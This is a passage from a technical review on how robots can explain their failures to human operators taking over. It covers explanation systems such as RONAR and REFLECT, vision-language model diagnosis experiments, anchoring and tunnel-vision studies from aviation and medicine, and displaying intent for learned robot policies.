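Movement was a poor guide to when failures happened. The recordings averaged about 204 seconds, so 22 evenly spaced moments would catch about 32% of failures that happened at random times. A method that looks for movement may miss so many failures because a robot in trouble often slows down or stops. The kitchen arm, for example, barely moves while it strains against the cable. Most of RONAR's success came from the steps in the plan, but a robot with a learned policy may have no such steps to record.

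The third step can omit the cause even when the software has picked the right moment. REFLECT describes a scene as a list of objects and their relationships, such as "apple is inside white bowl". It can identify eight relationships from the objects' measured shapes and positions. For example, one object is "inside" another if more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outer boundary. If the detector recognised the lamp cable, REFLECT could record it as "near" the cup but not as "caught on" it, because none of the eight relationships has that meaning.

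REFLECT then gives the language model the scene at the end of each step and prompts it to judge whether the robot achieved that step's goal. At the first "no", it supplies the history up to that point and prompts the model for the cause. In one simulated run, a robot had to fill a pot with water and put it on a burner. The check failed at 44 seconds, when the robot tried to put down a pot it wasn't holding. The history included the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so the model could trace the failure to that moment. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, REFLECT prompts the model to identify what was wrong with the plan.

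### What a free summary leaves out

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones, with GPT-4 as the language model. Human judges decided whether each explanation was correct and informative. The table covers failures in carrying out a plan and leaves out those where the plan itself was wrong. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Method | Correct, simulated (of 43) | Correct, real (of 16) |
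|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 38 | 11 |
| REFLECT without sound | Not reported | 8 |
| Only the scene at the end of each step | 33 | 9 |
| Full history in one go, without checking each step | 20 | 7 |
| Language model first summarises all the sensor text | 24 | 6 |
| Ordinary image captions | Not reported | 1 |

With only 16 real failures, a difference of two or three could be chance, but the simulated failures showed the same pattern. The results for the free summary matter most for handover briefings, because asking a model to "summarise what happened" is the obvious way to produce a briefing. In one example, a robot failed to pick up an egg because the fridge was closed. The free summary mentioned the attempt and the empty gripper but left out the closed fridge, so the explanation based on it missed the cause.

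The simulated scores are also too favorable, because REFLECT received the exact list of objects and their states from the simulator. For the real failures, a person steered the arm to imitate a robot's mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that REFLECT is less effective for failures of low-level control and that it assumes nothing else in the scene moves. In the kitchen, the child and the creeping base both violate that assumption.

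REFLECT's explanations helped another program plan recoveries, raising the number of successful plans from 18 to 34 across the 43 simulated failures. Explanations may also help people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Das, Banerjee and Chernova as showing that good explanations help non-experts understand a failure and assist the robot.

### Three lengths of briefing

An accurate summary can still be too long to read during a takeover. RONAR lets the user choose between three modes. Alert mode gives only what needs the user's attention. Info mode summarises what the robot sees, its own state and its plan in a few sentences, without numbers or the names of parts. Debug mode includes everything. The kitchen examples below are invented, and the times assume that the operator reads four words a second.

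| Mode | What the kitchen operator might read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Lift met resistance and stopped. Base still moving towards table leg. | 3 seconds |
| Info | The robot was taking a cup to the sink. It lifted the cup a few centimetres, met resistance and stopped. The base is still moving slowly towards the table leg. | 8 seconds |
| Debug | About 200 words, including the position, speed and force of each joint | 50 seconds |

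A kitchen operator would probably do best with the alert first and the info text beside the replay. The debug text suits an engineer who examines the failure the next day. But the lifting force is the best clue that something is wrong with the "heavy cup" diagnosis, and only the debug text would give it as a number. A short briefing may therefore need one or two readings from the debug text.

### Do people find the fault sooner?

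Wang and colleagues tested RONAR's accounts on 24 people, most of whom had little experience with the robot in the recordings. The failures came from a collection of 70 recorded household tasks. (The paper gives the number of failures in the collection as 76, but its table adds up to 73.) Each participant saw four failures from a task in which the robot had to put a dirty cup in the sink. They used a different display for each one:

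- the video alone
- the video with graphs of all the sensor readings
- the video with key moments and the current step of the plan
- the same display with RONAR's alert and info texts

People spent significantly less time analysing failures with RONAR's text than with video alone. The evidence on accuracy is less clear, because the paper says in one sentence that people were most accurate with the full display and in the next that they were about equally accurate with the full display and the video. Adding the sensor graphs to the video did not make people more accurate. Participants had to work out for themselves which readings mattered.

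In one failure, the robot's extended arm hit a chair that the camera didn't show, and most participants thought the robot had failed to find the sink. RONAR's text didn't identify the collision, but it gave people a reason to consider one. It mentioned that the arm was slightly extended while the robot was moving and turning quickly, and it warned of a possible obstruction.

The time measured in this experiment differs from the time an operator needs to understand a failure during a takeover. Participants first had to say when the failure happened. The experimenters then showed them the correct time and restarted the clock for the explanation, so the second measurement shows how quickly people explained a failure once they knew when it had happened. Participants also worked from recordings, so nothing was still moving, and the text was ready when they started. Wang and colleagues say the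 two rounds of summarising make the system slow in live use.

### Catching up on 40 minutes

A longer absence makes it harder to know what the summary should include. In *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024) had 30 people answer questions about 40-minute videos from robots searching tunnels and other underground spaces. Some questions were about objects, such as how many blue barrels the robot had passed, and others were about events, such as whether it had knocked down a door.

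Each participant did one task with only the full video, which they could play at up to eight times normal speed. In the other three tasks, they also had a summary in the form of a storyboard of still pictures, a short video or a text. Half the participants got generic summaries. The other half typed in what they wanted to know, and the software produced a summary to match. The figures below are estimates calculated from the paper's regression results.

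| What people had | Correct, object questions | Correct, event questions | Time on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video only | 36% | 51% | 474 s |
| Generic text | 14% | 33% | 354 s |
| Generic storyboard | 50% | 28% | 428 s |
| Generic short video | 29% | 64% | 552 s |
| Text on request | 29% | 56% | 540 s |
| Storyboard on request | 72% | 50% | 613 s |
| Short video on request | 51% | 82% | 738 s |

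With the generic text, people finished about two minutes sooner than with the full video but answered far fewer questions correctly. With summaries on request, they were significantly more accurate than with the full video but took about two and a half minutes longer on average, partly because they had to wait for the software. People with summaries could also play the full video only at normal speed, which put them at a disadvantage when they wanted to check something.

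Each format had a weakness that would matter in the kitchen. Storyboards showed objects well but events poorly. The generic storyboard included a picture of the fallen door, but 12 of the 15 people who saw the storyboard didn't say that the robot had knocked the door down. A still picture of a cable beside a cup could mislead an operator in the same way, since it wouldn't show the cable pulling tight. Participants liked text least, mainly because it gave them no evidence to check. Even the short videos could leave out something important. There were two blue barrels, but the summaries often showed only the more obvious one, and 16 of the 30 people said there was one.

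These people answered questions about a robot's history and were not asked to diagnose a failure, but the results are another reason to show an explanation next to the evidence for it. An operator who reads that the arm met resistance should be able to select those words and see that moment in the video.

### When the cause isn't in the picture

Diagnosis depends first on whether the data contain the cause. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up and carry an object. They caused grasp failures by weakening the grip or by making the object heavier or more slippery, so they knew the true cause of every failure.

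The researchers first trained ordinary classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to identify the cause of a failure. A classifier that used readings from the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. The best one that used camera pictures was right 55% of the time, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common cause. The camera was the useful sensor when the robot couldn't find its target because something hid it, the room was dark, the object was missing or the instruction used an unfamiliar name. Pictures alone identified 91% of those causes.

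This contrast comes partly from how Pathak and Krishna created the failures. Their simulator doesn't show the visible effects of weight, grip force or friction, whereas a real camera might show a loaded arm sagging. They also found that a high score can be misleading. A classifier that detected failures in putting objects down was right 99.8% of the time, but only 60.5% from a new camera angle, because it had partly learned where the container usually appeared in the picture.

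Next, they gave six vision-language models eight pictures from each failed attempt and a list of possible causes. They repeated the test for grasp failures with the force readings written out as ten lines of text. The table shows how many of 35 grasp failures each model diagnosed correctly when it had to choose a cause. Always choosing the most common cause would have been correct for 14.

| Model | Pictures | Force data as text | Both |
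|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| InternVL3 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Pixtral | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 19 | 11 |

With pictures alone, every model did worse than always guessing the most common cause. Four of the six did better than that baseline with the force data, and Qwen did so when given both pictures and force data. For any one model, a lead of two to five correct answers over the baseline could be luck, but the overall pattern is more convincing. No model came close to the simple classifier, which would get about 34 or 35 answers right.

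The models also did badly with pictures on the failures to find an object, although the pictures usually contained the answer. According to the paper's abstract, their accuracy from pictures was never above the guessing baseline. But two models did slightly better than that when they had to choose a cause, getting 14 and 15 right out of 36, compared with 11 for always choosing the most common cause.

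Some models appeared cautious when they could answer "cannot be determined", but in many cases this depended on where that answer appeared in the list. Pathak and Krishna tested six combinations of model and failure type with the option first and last. In three of them, moving it from last to first cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. With the option first, one model chose whichever answer was second for 33 of 35 grasp failures. The two Cosmos models kept refusing to diagnose grasp failures from pictures wherever the option appeared.

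The models' stated confidence was useless. Qwen gave 50% for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100%, even when it answered that nobody could tell. Only Pixtral's internal probabilities were helpful, and only when it had the force data. An operator who saw only Pixtral's written answer wouldn't see these probabilities.

These models had between 7 and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so they were far from the strongest available. A larger model may well recognise more from the same pictures and score higher, but it still can't recover a force that the pictures don't show, so the finding about sensors should apply to larger models too.

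### What to feed the model

The same experiments suggest that the models find it easier to write an explanation than to work out the cause of a failure from pictures. Two of the models chose the right cause 90% and 100% of the time when Pathak and Krishna gave them a single sentence stating the relevant fact about the scene. With only pictures and no list of causes, those models were right 8% and 0% of the time. They produced plausible stories about bad gripper positions, and one described a hidden milk carton as if it were visible on the table. An operator could not tell from the wording that such an account was wrong.

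It therefore seems better to have other software establish the facts and let the language model put them into words. For the kitchen robot, those facts would include when the lifting force rose, how far the cup had moved by then, whether the gripper slipped and which objects were touching the cup. A developer can also use the test with the reordered list, since a diagnosis that changes when the possible causes are shuffled isn't based on the evidence.

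A classifier can only name causes from its training. One trained on weak grips, heavy objects and slippery objects would have to put the snagged cup into one of those three categories, most likely "heavy", and the force data would support that wrong diagnosis. The camera could show the cable, so the briefing needs camera images as well as force data, along with a category for causes that don't fit the others.

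Training a model on robot failures improves its answers but doesn't remove this problem. In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 9,440 recordings of failed attempts, nearly all of them simulated, and more than 78,000 questions and answers about them. They used part of this collection to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. It analysed failures 34.1% more accurately than GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024, and answered about three times as fast. When it supervised a real robot and suggested corrections, the robot's success rate across four tasks rose by 29.1% in relative terms.

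The training covered six kinds of failure: a missing step, the wrong object, the wrong position, the wrong angle, a poor grip and bad timing. All six are mistakes by the robot, so a cable that holds the cup down fits none of them well. The scores for written explanations also call for some caution, because GPT-4o produced the reference answers from the video and a description of the staged error, and another language model graded the explanations against several criteria. Ye and colleagues did have people screen the data. However, a high grade doesn't show that an operator would diagnose the failure sooner.

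### When the robot should ask, and how

A robot that can diagnose its own failures also has to decide whether to act on the diagnosis or call an operator. Pathak and Krishna treat this as a comparison of costs. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit. A wrong repair costs 10, and the robot then has to pay 1 more for the right one. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it costs on average

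p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

Asking a person costs 3 units for the interruption. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, so asking costs

3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal when p is about 0.59, so a robot that is right less often than that should ask. The models didn't follow this rule, and they barely changed how often they asked when the cost of a question rose from 1 unit to 10. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring the model's accuracy on staged failures before the robot enters service, and using that figure instead of the model's stated confidence.

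The wording of a model's question also affects what the operator checks. The two models studied most closely never generated a question asking what had gone wrong. Most of their questions asked the person to confirm a cause the model already favoured, sometimes just after answering that the cause couldn't be determined. For example, "Is the cup too heavy?" directs the operator to the cup's weight, whereas "The lift met resistance. What is holding the cup?" would at least direct them to the handle.

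A model can also misunderstand the person. The simulated person in these tests normally used the same words as the list of causes. When the replies instead described what someone might have noticed, such as an object sliding out of the fingers, Qwen's final accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. Two of the other three models tested this way were much less affected. An operator who has worked out the cause may therefore do better to choose it from a list than to describe it in a message.

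*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested generated help requests with live operators. Two robots had to collect six pieces of rubbish from a mock home within 25 minutes. When a robot failed to find or pick up an object, a language model could write a request, for example telling the operator that the robot couldn't find the object and asking them to grasp it. The operator then took control through a headset and reported the result, and the model updated its plan.

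The 12 participants collected an average of 1.6 pieces this way. The robots collected none on their own, and participants who controlled them throughout collected 2.7. The robots' ability to call for help was clearly useful, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the written request, because every operator who received a call for help also received the text. Hasegawa and colleagues measured rubbish collected and workload, not how quickly operators understood the problem.

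The experiment also exposed a weakness in requests based on the last failed action. Without help, the robot sometimes dropped an object without noticing and then kept searching for it. A request written at that point could correctly state that the robot can't find the bottle but omit that the bottle has just fallen on the floor. To include the fall, the model would need the earlier grip readings.

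### Waiting for the text

Katuwandeniya and colleagues measured how long a powerful data-centre processor took to produce summaries on request. Storyboards took 9 seconds on average, short videos 16 and text summaries 23. Text took longest because the software had to assemble the short video first. Newer systems may be faster, but in the earlier break-even example a correct briefing saved only 12 seconds of inference, so a 23-second wait would always lose time.

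RONAR's design partly solves this problem because it adds to its account at each key moment, so most of the history is already written when the robot fails. But with about 30 key moments in 204 seconds, it would have to finish a new passage roughly every 7 seconds to keep up. A quicker option is to immediately show a template sentence filled in with the robot's last action and the reason it stopped, then add the model's account when it is ready. The operator could start looking at the cup in the meantime.

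Some operators have time to wait for a summary. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026), from NATO's maritime research centre, describes sea trials in which several minor faults occur together, such as a restarted sensor process and a weakening acoustic link. The operator has to work out which changed first and which were only consequences. The paper proposes that a language model with no control over the vehicle assemble the logs and alarms into a short chronology and rank the possible causes. A model on board could also choose which information to send when the link is too slow for all of it.

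Celi and colleagues present a proposal rather than an experiment, and suggest measuring its success by time-to-diagnosis, operator workload and the quality of decisions. The experiments with RONAR, the tunnel robots and the rubbish collectors each left out part of that test. A fuller test would time live operators from the takeover request, with and without the generated text, and include the time they spend waiting for the text.

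## Experiments on anchoring and tunnel vision

A briefing can be short, clear and quick to arrive and still do harm. For example, the kitchen robot's briefing might read "Object slipped. Grip again." when the lamp cable has caught the cup's handle and the child has put a hand next to the gripper.

The operator may accept the slip as the cause and order a firmer grip, even though the video shows the cable. This is anchoring, or holding to the first explanation and adjusting too little when the evidence disagrees. The operator may also watch the cup so closely that they miss the child's hand. This is attentional tunnelling, or fixing attention on one display or explanation and missing other things that matter. Anchoring does harm mainly when the briefing is wrong, but even a correct briefing can cause tunnelling, because an operator rightly told that the cup slipped could still miss the hand.

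*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates anchoring, which affects how much weight people give to the evidence they see, from confirmation bias, which affects which evidence they look for. An anchored operator might notice the cable but dismiss it, while one with confirmation bias might never look at the handle. Recording only the final diagnosis in an experiment isn't enough to distinguish the two biases.

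Most of the evidence on anchoring and tunnel vision comes from cockpits, cars and hospitals. A few of the experiments below used robots, and only one used takeover requests.

### Missing what the display leaves out

Wickens and Alexander (2009) reported that pilots attending to compelling cockpit displays often missed events outside the aircraft, such as an obstacle on the runway. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled 26 flight studies in *Predicting the Unpredictable* to estimate how often pilots miss such events. The events were clearly visible, but nobody had warned the pilots about them.

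Two of the displays resemble displays for robot operators. A head-up display puts flight data in the pilot's view through the windscreen. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned flight path in perspective, much like a path drawn for a robot.

| Events outside the aircraft | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up display | 36% | 27% |
| Highway in the sky | 45% | 22% |
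| Highway in the sky, first surprising event only | 55% | 33% |

The highway doubled the miss rate partly because, in all ten studies that used one, it was on the instrument panel, so pilots had to look down to follow it. A path drawn over an operator's video doesn't take their eyes off the scene, so the smaller effect of the head-up display is probably a better guide to its effect. However, Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, tested 40 pilots and found that those with a tunnel-shaped path display were more likely to notice a change in the weather.

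*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) used a model of attention to predict such misses. In the model, people look more at places that are conspicuous, easy to look at, likely to change and important to their task. The best-fitting version assumed two looks per second and counted an event as missed if no look landed on it within 7.5 seconds. Its predictions for six conditions correlated with the pooled miss rates at 0.72.

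A simplified version shows how a briefing could hide the child's hand. If each look independently has probability p of landing on the hand, the chance that all 15 looks miss it is

(1 − p)¹⁵

In an invented example, if 10% of an operator's looks normally land on the hand, the operator would miss it 21% of the time. If the briefing draws attention to the gripper and that share falls to 3%, the operator would miss the hand 63% of the time.

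People can look directly at something without noticing it. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) had 24 people drive on real roads while reading text messages on a head-up display. The drivers also had to report the brake lights of the car ahead, and a target and a child mannequin at the roadside. They completely missed 42 of 576 events, 38 of them during a message. Eye tracking showed that they had looked directly at 33 of the 42 missed events.

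No driver missed the child, and 29 of those 33 events were brake lights. This is weak evidence that an operator would notice the hand in the kitchen, and weaker evidence that they would notice the cable. But the drivers knew what to look for, unlike an operator whose briefing mentions only a slipped object.

Evidence from a real robot is less alarming. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), 30 people worked alongside a four-legged robot in a mock search-and-rescue task. Half wore augmented reality glasses and half got the same information on a phone. At the first of three pauses for SAGAT questions, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. But the glasses didn't improve awareness of a remote-controlled car, an overhead obstacle or a person walking in.

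People wearing the glasses spent less time looking at the map, but they spent more of the time saved looking at the virtual graphics than at the room. They were no less aware of their surroundings than phone users, so the experiment doesn't show that the glasses caused tunnel vision. It also had no group without a display, and nobody took over from a robot.

Operators can develop tunnel vision even without a briefing. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists dealing with a fault among the causes. A good briefing might therefore reduce tunnel vision by helping the operator diagnose the fault faster, although a narrow briefing can also cause it.

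### Starting from someone else's diagnosis

To measure anchoring in the diagnosis of robot failures, researchers would need to compare people given a correct explanation, people given a wrong one and people given none. Two robot experiments made part of this comparison. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), people diagnosed six simulated failures without help, then another 12 with either a hand-written explanation or none. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021) used 16 failures without explanations and 16 with them. These experiments can measure how much an explanation helps, but not how much a wrong one harms.

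Doctors often receive a patient along with a colleague's suggested diagnosis, so medical researchers have compared the effects of correct suggestions, wrong suggestions and no suggestion. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six referral letters: two with a correct suggestion, two with a wrong one and two with none. The main analysis covered 39 interns.

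| Suggestion in the letter | Accuracy (0–1) | Diagnoses considered | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.85 | 120 |
| Correct | 0.57 | 1.52 | 134 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 1.42 | 140 |

Only the number of diagnoses the interns considered differed significantly. Wrong suggestions didn't measurably reduce accuracy, and correct ones didn't save time. Each intern saw only two cases of each kind, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. For the kitchen operator, considering fewer causes would matter most if the first remedy failed and they had no other idea to try.

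A wrong suggestion can also slow people down. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents (doctors in specialist training) spent longer on cases with a wrong suggestion than on those with a correct one. The pilot study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* associated anchoring with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. Anchoring may not have caused the delay, since difficult cases could produce both.

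*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much more vulnerable than the interns had been. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These drops combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, because wrong suggestions are compared with correct ones rather than with no suggestions.

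The interns had a written description that they could check against the suggestion, while the radiologists had to make a subtle judgement about an image. An operator looking at a dim picture of a cup may be more like the radiologists. But robot failures often leave a clear physical trace, such as a force reading, that the operator could use to catch a wrong diagnosis.

Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, tested whether a run of correct suggestions made 38 residents less careful. Half evaluated four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the rest had the reverse order. The order made no difference. This is only weak evidence that correct briefings won't make operators less careful, because an operator might see hundreds of them before a wrong one.

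The wording of a handoff can also affect what people remember. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, clinicians received patient handoffs worded in biased or neutral language. They treated the bias as a key point 53% of the time after biased handoffs and 14% after neutral ones. Those who did so recalled the clinical information correctly 85% of the time, compared with 93% for the rest. This looks more like tunnelling than anchoring, although these clinicians may simply have been less attentive. The result is a reason to leave phrases such as "failed again" out of a robot's briefing.

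### An old picture at a takeover request

The experiment closest to a robot takeover comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people simulated videos of a ground vehicle with a drone flying about 10 seconds ahead. The vehicle stopped at a narrow passage and sent a takeover request, along with a picture the drone had taken earlier. Participants chose whether to take over or let the vehicle continue.

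In the trials that Andersson and Othman analysed, the vehicle's own camera always showed a clear path. In half of them, the drone's camera showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. People took over in 31.8% of trials when the two views conflicted and 7.6% when they agreed. Each person made four decisions of each kind, so these rates correspond to 42 and 10 takeovers.

The old picture clearly influenced people, but not necessarily through anchoring. Taking over had no downside, because the video ended immediately after the choice, so some people may just have been cautious. Most trusted the live view, and on average they rated the reliability of the vehicle's information 5.7 out of 7 and the drone's 3.2.

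Conflict didn't significantly lengthen decisions, which averaged 3.6 seconds. But in three of the four types of video, the drone's picture appeared by accident 4 to 7 seconds before the request, so people could start resolving the conflict before timing began.

The experiment also tested only false alarms. The drone's picture never showed a clear path when something was blocking it. Missing an obstacle is more dangerous than a false alarm, and more like a briefing that omits the child's hand. Participants had been watching from the start, unlike an operator who has just arrived.

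Several participants weren't sure how old the picture was, and Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference. The convoy results with time stamps are a reason to test the wording first.

### Wrong explanations from language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of an explanation affects how people handle its mistakes (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). They gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without help, and the others received GPT-4 output in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation accompanying the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

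| Format | Average length | Wrong diagnoses followed | Accuracy compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five | 209 words | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 30% | +12.2 points |

The ranked list did worst, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The comparison isn't completely fair, because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in different formats. Its first answer was right 65% of the time in the list format, 75% in the single-diagnosis format and 80% in the reasoning format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning format had no significant advantage, so some of its benefit probably came from GPT-4's more accurate diagnoses.

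GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people gave an answer, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answer. After reading GPT-5.1's analyses, they changed wrong answers to right ones in 25.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 2.4%. With a much smaller Llama model, they changed right answers to wrong ones in 6.6% of cases. These are shares of all cases, so they don't show how often people followed a wrong analysis, and a model that is rarely wrong could still be very persuasive when it is.

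More reasoning by the model may not help once its answer is biased. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but much less when they were biased. Further analysis by the model didn't restore the lost benefit.

None of these experiments involved robots or takeovers. They help predict how people respond to fluent explanations, but the participants didn't have to watch a moving machine while they read.

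### What the remedies cost

In the earlier break-even example, a briefing that was right 90% of the time saved an average of 5.3 seconds, before counting harm from wrong actions. If each wrong briefing causes harm equivalent to h seconds, and a remedy adds s seconds but prevents a share k of that harm, the net saving is

5.3 − s − 0.1(1 − k)h

If h is 60, the briefing loses a net 0.7 seconds without a remedy. With a 2-second remedy that prevents half the harm, it saves 0.3 seconds. A 5-second remedy would have to prevent more than 83% of the harm to be worth adding.

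The times below are estimates, based on the same reading speed of four words per second as before.

| Remedy | In the kitchen | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before conclusion | "Force rose; grip held." | 1 second |
| Two causes instead of one | "Or caught on something." | 1 second, plus checking |
| Link to the video frame | Open and watch a 3-second clip | 4 to 5 seconds if used |
| List of what the software didn't check | "Not checked: people near arm, objects touching cup." | 2 seconds |
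| First look before reading | Study the live picture before the text appears | 3 seconds, or none if the text isn't ready |

The step-by-step format is the closest test of putting evidence first, because it presented reasoning that led to the diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with it as with a single diagnosis. It would also take about 31 seconds longer to read, far more time than a briefing saves. A single well-chosen sensor reading would take much less time. For example, "grip held" contradicts a diagnosis of "object slipped", so seeing both gives an operator an immediate reason to doubt the diagnosis.

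Listing more possible causes isn't necessarily safer. People followed a wrong first answer in the ranked list more often than a wrong single diagnosis, and the list would take about 36 seconds longer to read. Showing two causes with equal prominence might work better, but results from a ranked list of five can't show whether it does.

Linking statements to video is meant to make them easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that visual or written explanations don't reliably reduce this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A video link could have the same problem if it opens a close-up of the gripper that leaves out the cable, so the clip should show the wider scene.

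The closest evidence on the list of unchecked items comes from the pooled flight studies, where pilots missed 50% of the first unexpected events outside the aircraft but only 23% of later ones. Hooey and colleagues treat this as a benefit of forewarning, but the pilots had experienced an earlier event, which is probably more memorable than reading a warning. Operators may also stop reading a list that is always the same, so it should include only items that matter for the current failure.

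Letting operators look at the whole scene before they read the briefing seems promising because the text hasn't yet directed their attention. In the experiment with GPT-5.1, people committed to an answer before reading the analysis, and few switched from a right answer to a wrong one. But everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show that this protected them. The first look adds no time if it happens while the text is being generated. If the text is ready at once, delaying it by 3 seconds cancels more than half of the 5.3-second time saving.

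Another approach is to remove whatever is holding the operator's attention. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* describes an experiment in which a battery failure put a real ground robot and its operator in conflict over who was in control. The countermeasure removed information from the display to help the operator shift attention. In the kitchen, the software could briefly hide the briefing when a hand came near the gripper. But if it can detect the hand, it should stop the arm first.

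## Measurements on learned robot policies: is there an intent to show?

Most of the displays and briefings described so far need the robot's software to contain a goal and a reason, as the software in conventional robots usually does. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) compares two ways of building a self-driving car. A modular car has separate programs for perception, localisation, planning and control, so an engineer can trace a mistake to the program that made it. An end-to-end car uses one neural network to turn sensor readings directly into control commands, so it has no separate planner whose output a display could show.

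Robot arms controlled by learned policies have the same problem. Suppose the kitchen robot runs on a vision-language-action model and is told to "clear the table". The model predicts only a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk, and no part of the network has to represent "carry this cup to the sink". A designer can look for something like an intent in four places.

| Source | What the kitchen operator might see | Main weakness |
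|---|---|---|
| The action chunk | A ghost arm rising a little further | Gives no goal or reason |
| An intermediate output | The label "move cup to sink", or a predicted picture of the cup there | The movements may not match it |
| Written reasoning | "The cup is heavy, so lift harder." | The text may have no effect on the movements |
| Internal activations | "Target: cup", read from inside the network | The network may not use that information |

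### The instruction is a poor guide to the goal

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Encoded but Not in Control* why displaying the instruction itself as the robot's goal, though simpler, can fail. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach, such as "BBQ sauce" instead of "tomato sauce". The table shows which object the robot went for.

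| Policy | Setting | Newly requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Robot training data often pair a scene with a single task, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the picture. A policy that has practised many tasks in each scene might do better. But in most of these trials, a display that read "Goal: BBQ sauce" would have been wrong, and because the robot handled the tomato sauce skilfully, an operator watching it would have seen no sign of a fault.

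### The next movements

The action chunk is the most trustworthy of the four sources, because the robot is about to carry it out. Software can draw it as it would a conventional robot's planned path, but the chunk covers very little time. DeepThinkVLA, a research policy for robot arms, produces ten movements at once. At 20 movements a second, they would last half a second, which is too short for an operator to notice a problem and respond. Driving models predict further ahead. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 over 2.5 and 5 seconds.

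The chunk also doesn't include the consequences of the movement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that a future quantity depends on the present state, the planned actions and the physics of the scene. The kitchen robot's chunk would show the gripper rising, but to show the lamp falling, the display would need to predict what the cable does.

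Once the arm has stopped, the last chunk shows the movement that was planned before the stop, and a newly generated chunk shows the movement the arm would make if it resumed. An operator who sees that the arm would pull upwards again has a good reason not to press "continue", even without knowing about the cable.

### Labels, predicted pictures and paths

Some policies produce an intermediate output that extends further into the future than the chunk. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms: text, predicted images, and hidden values that people can't read. CoT-VLA, for example, predicts images of the future before it produces movements. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) alternates text with predicted images, which adds delay. A predicted picture of the cup in the sink would show the operator the goal at a glance.

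Other policies predict the gripper's path across the camera image. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that such paths, and descriptions of the next movement, improved control more than high-level task descriptions did. These paths and descriptions are therefore close to what an operator needs for the next few seconds, but they give less information about the overall goal.

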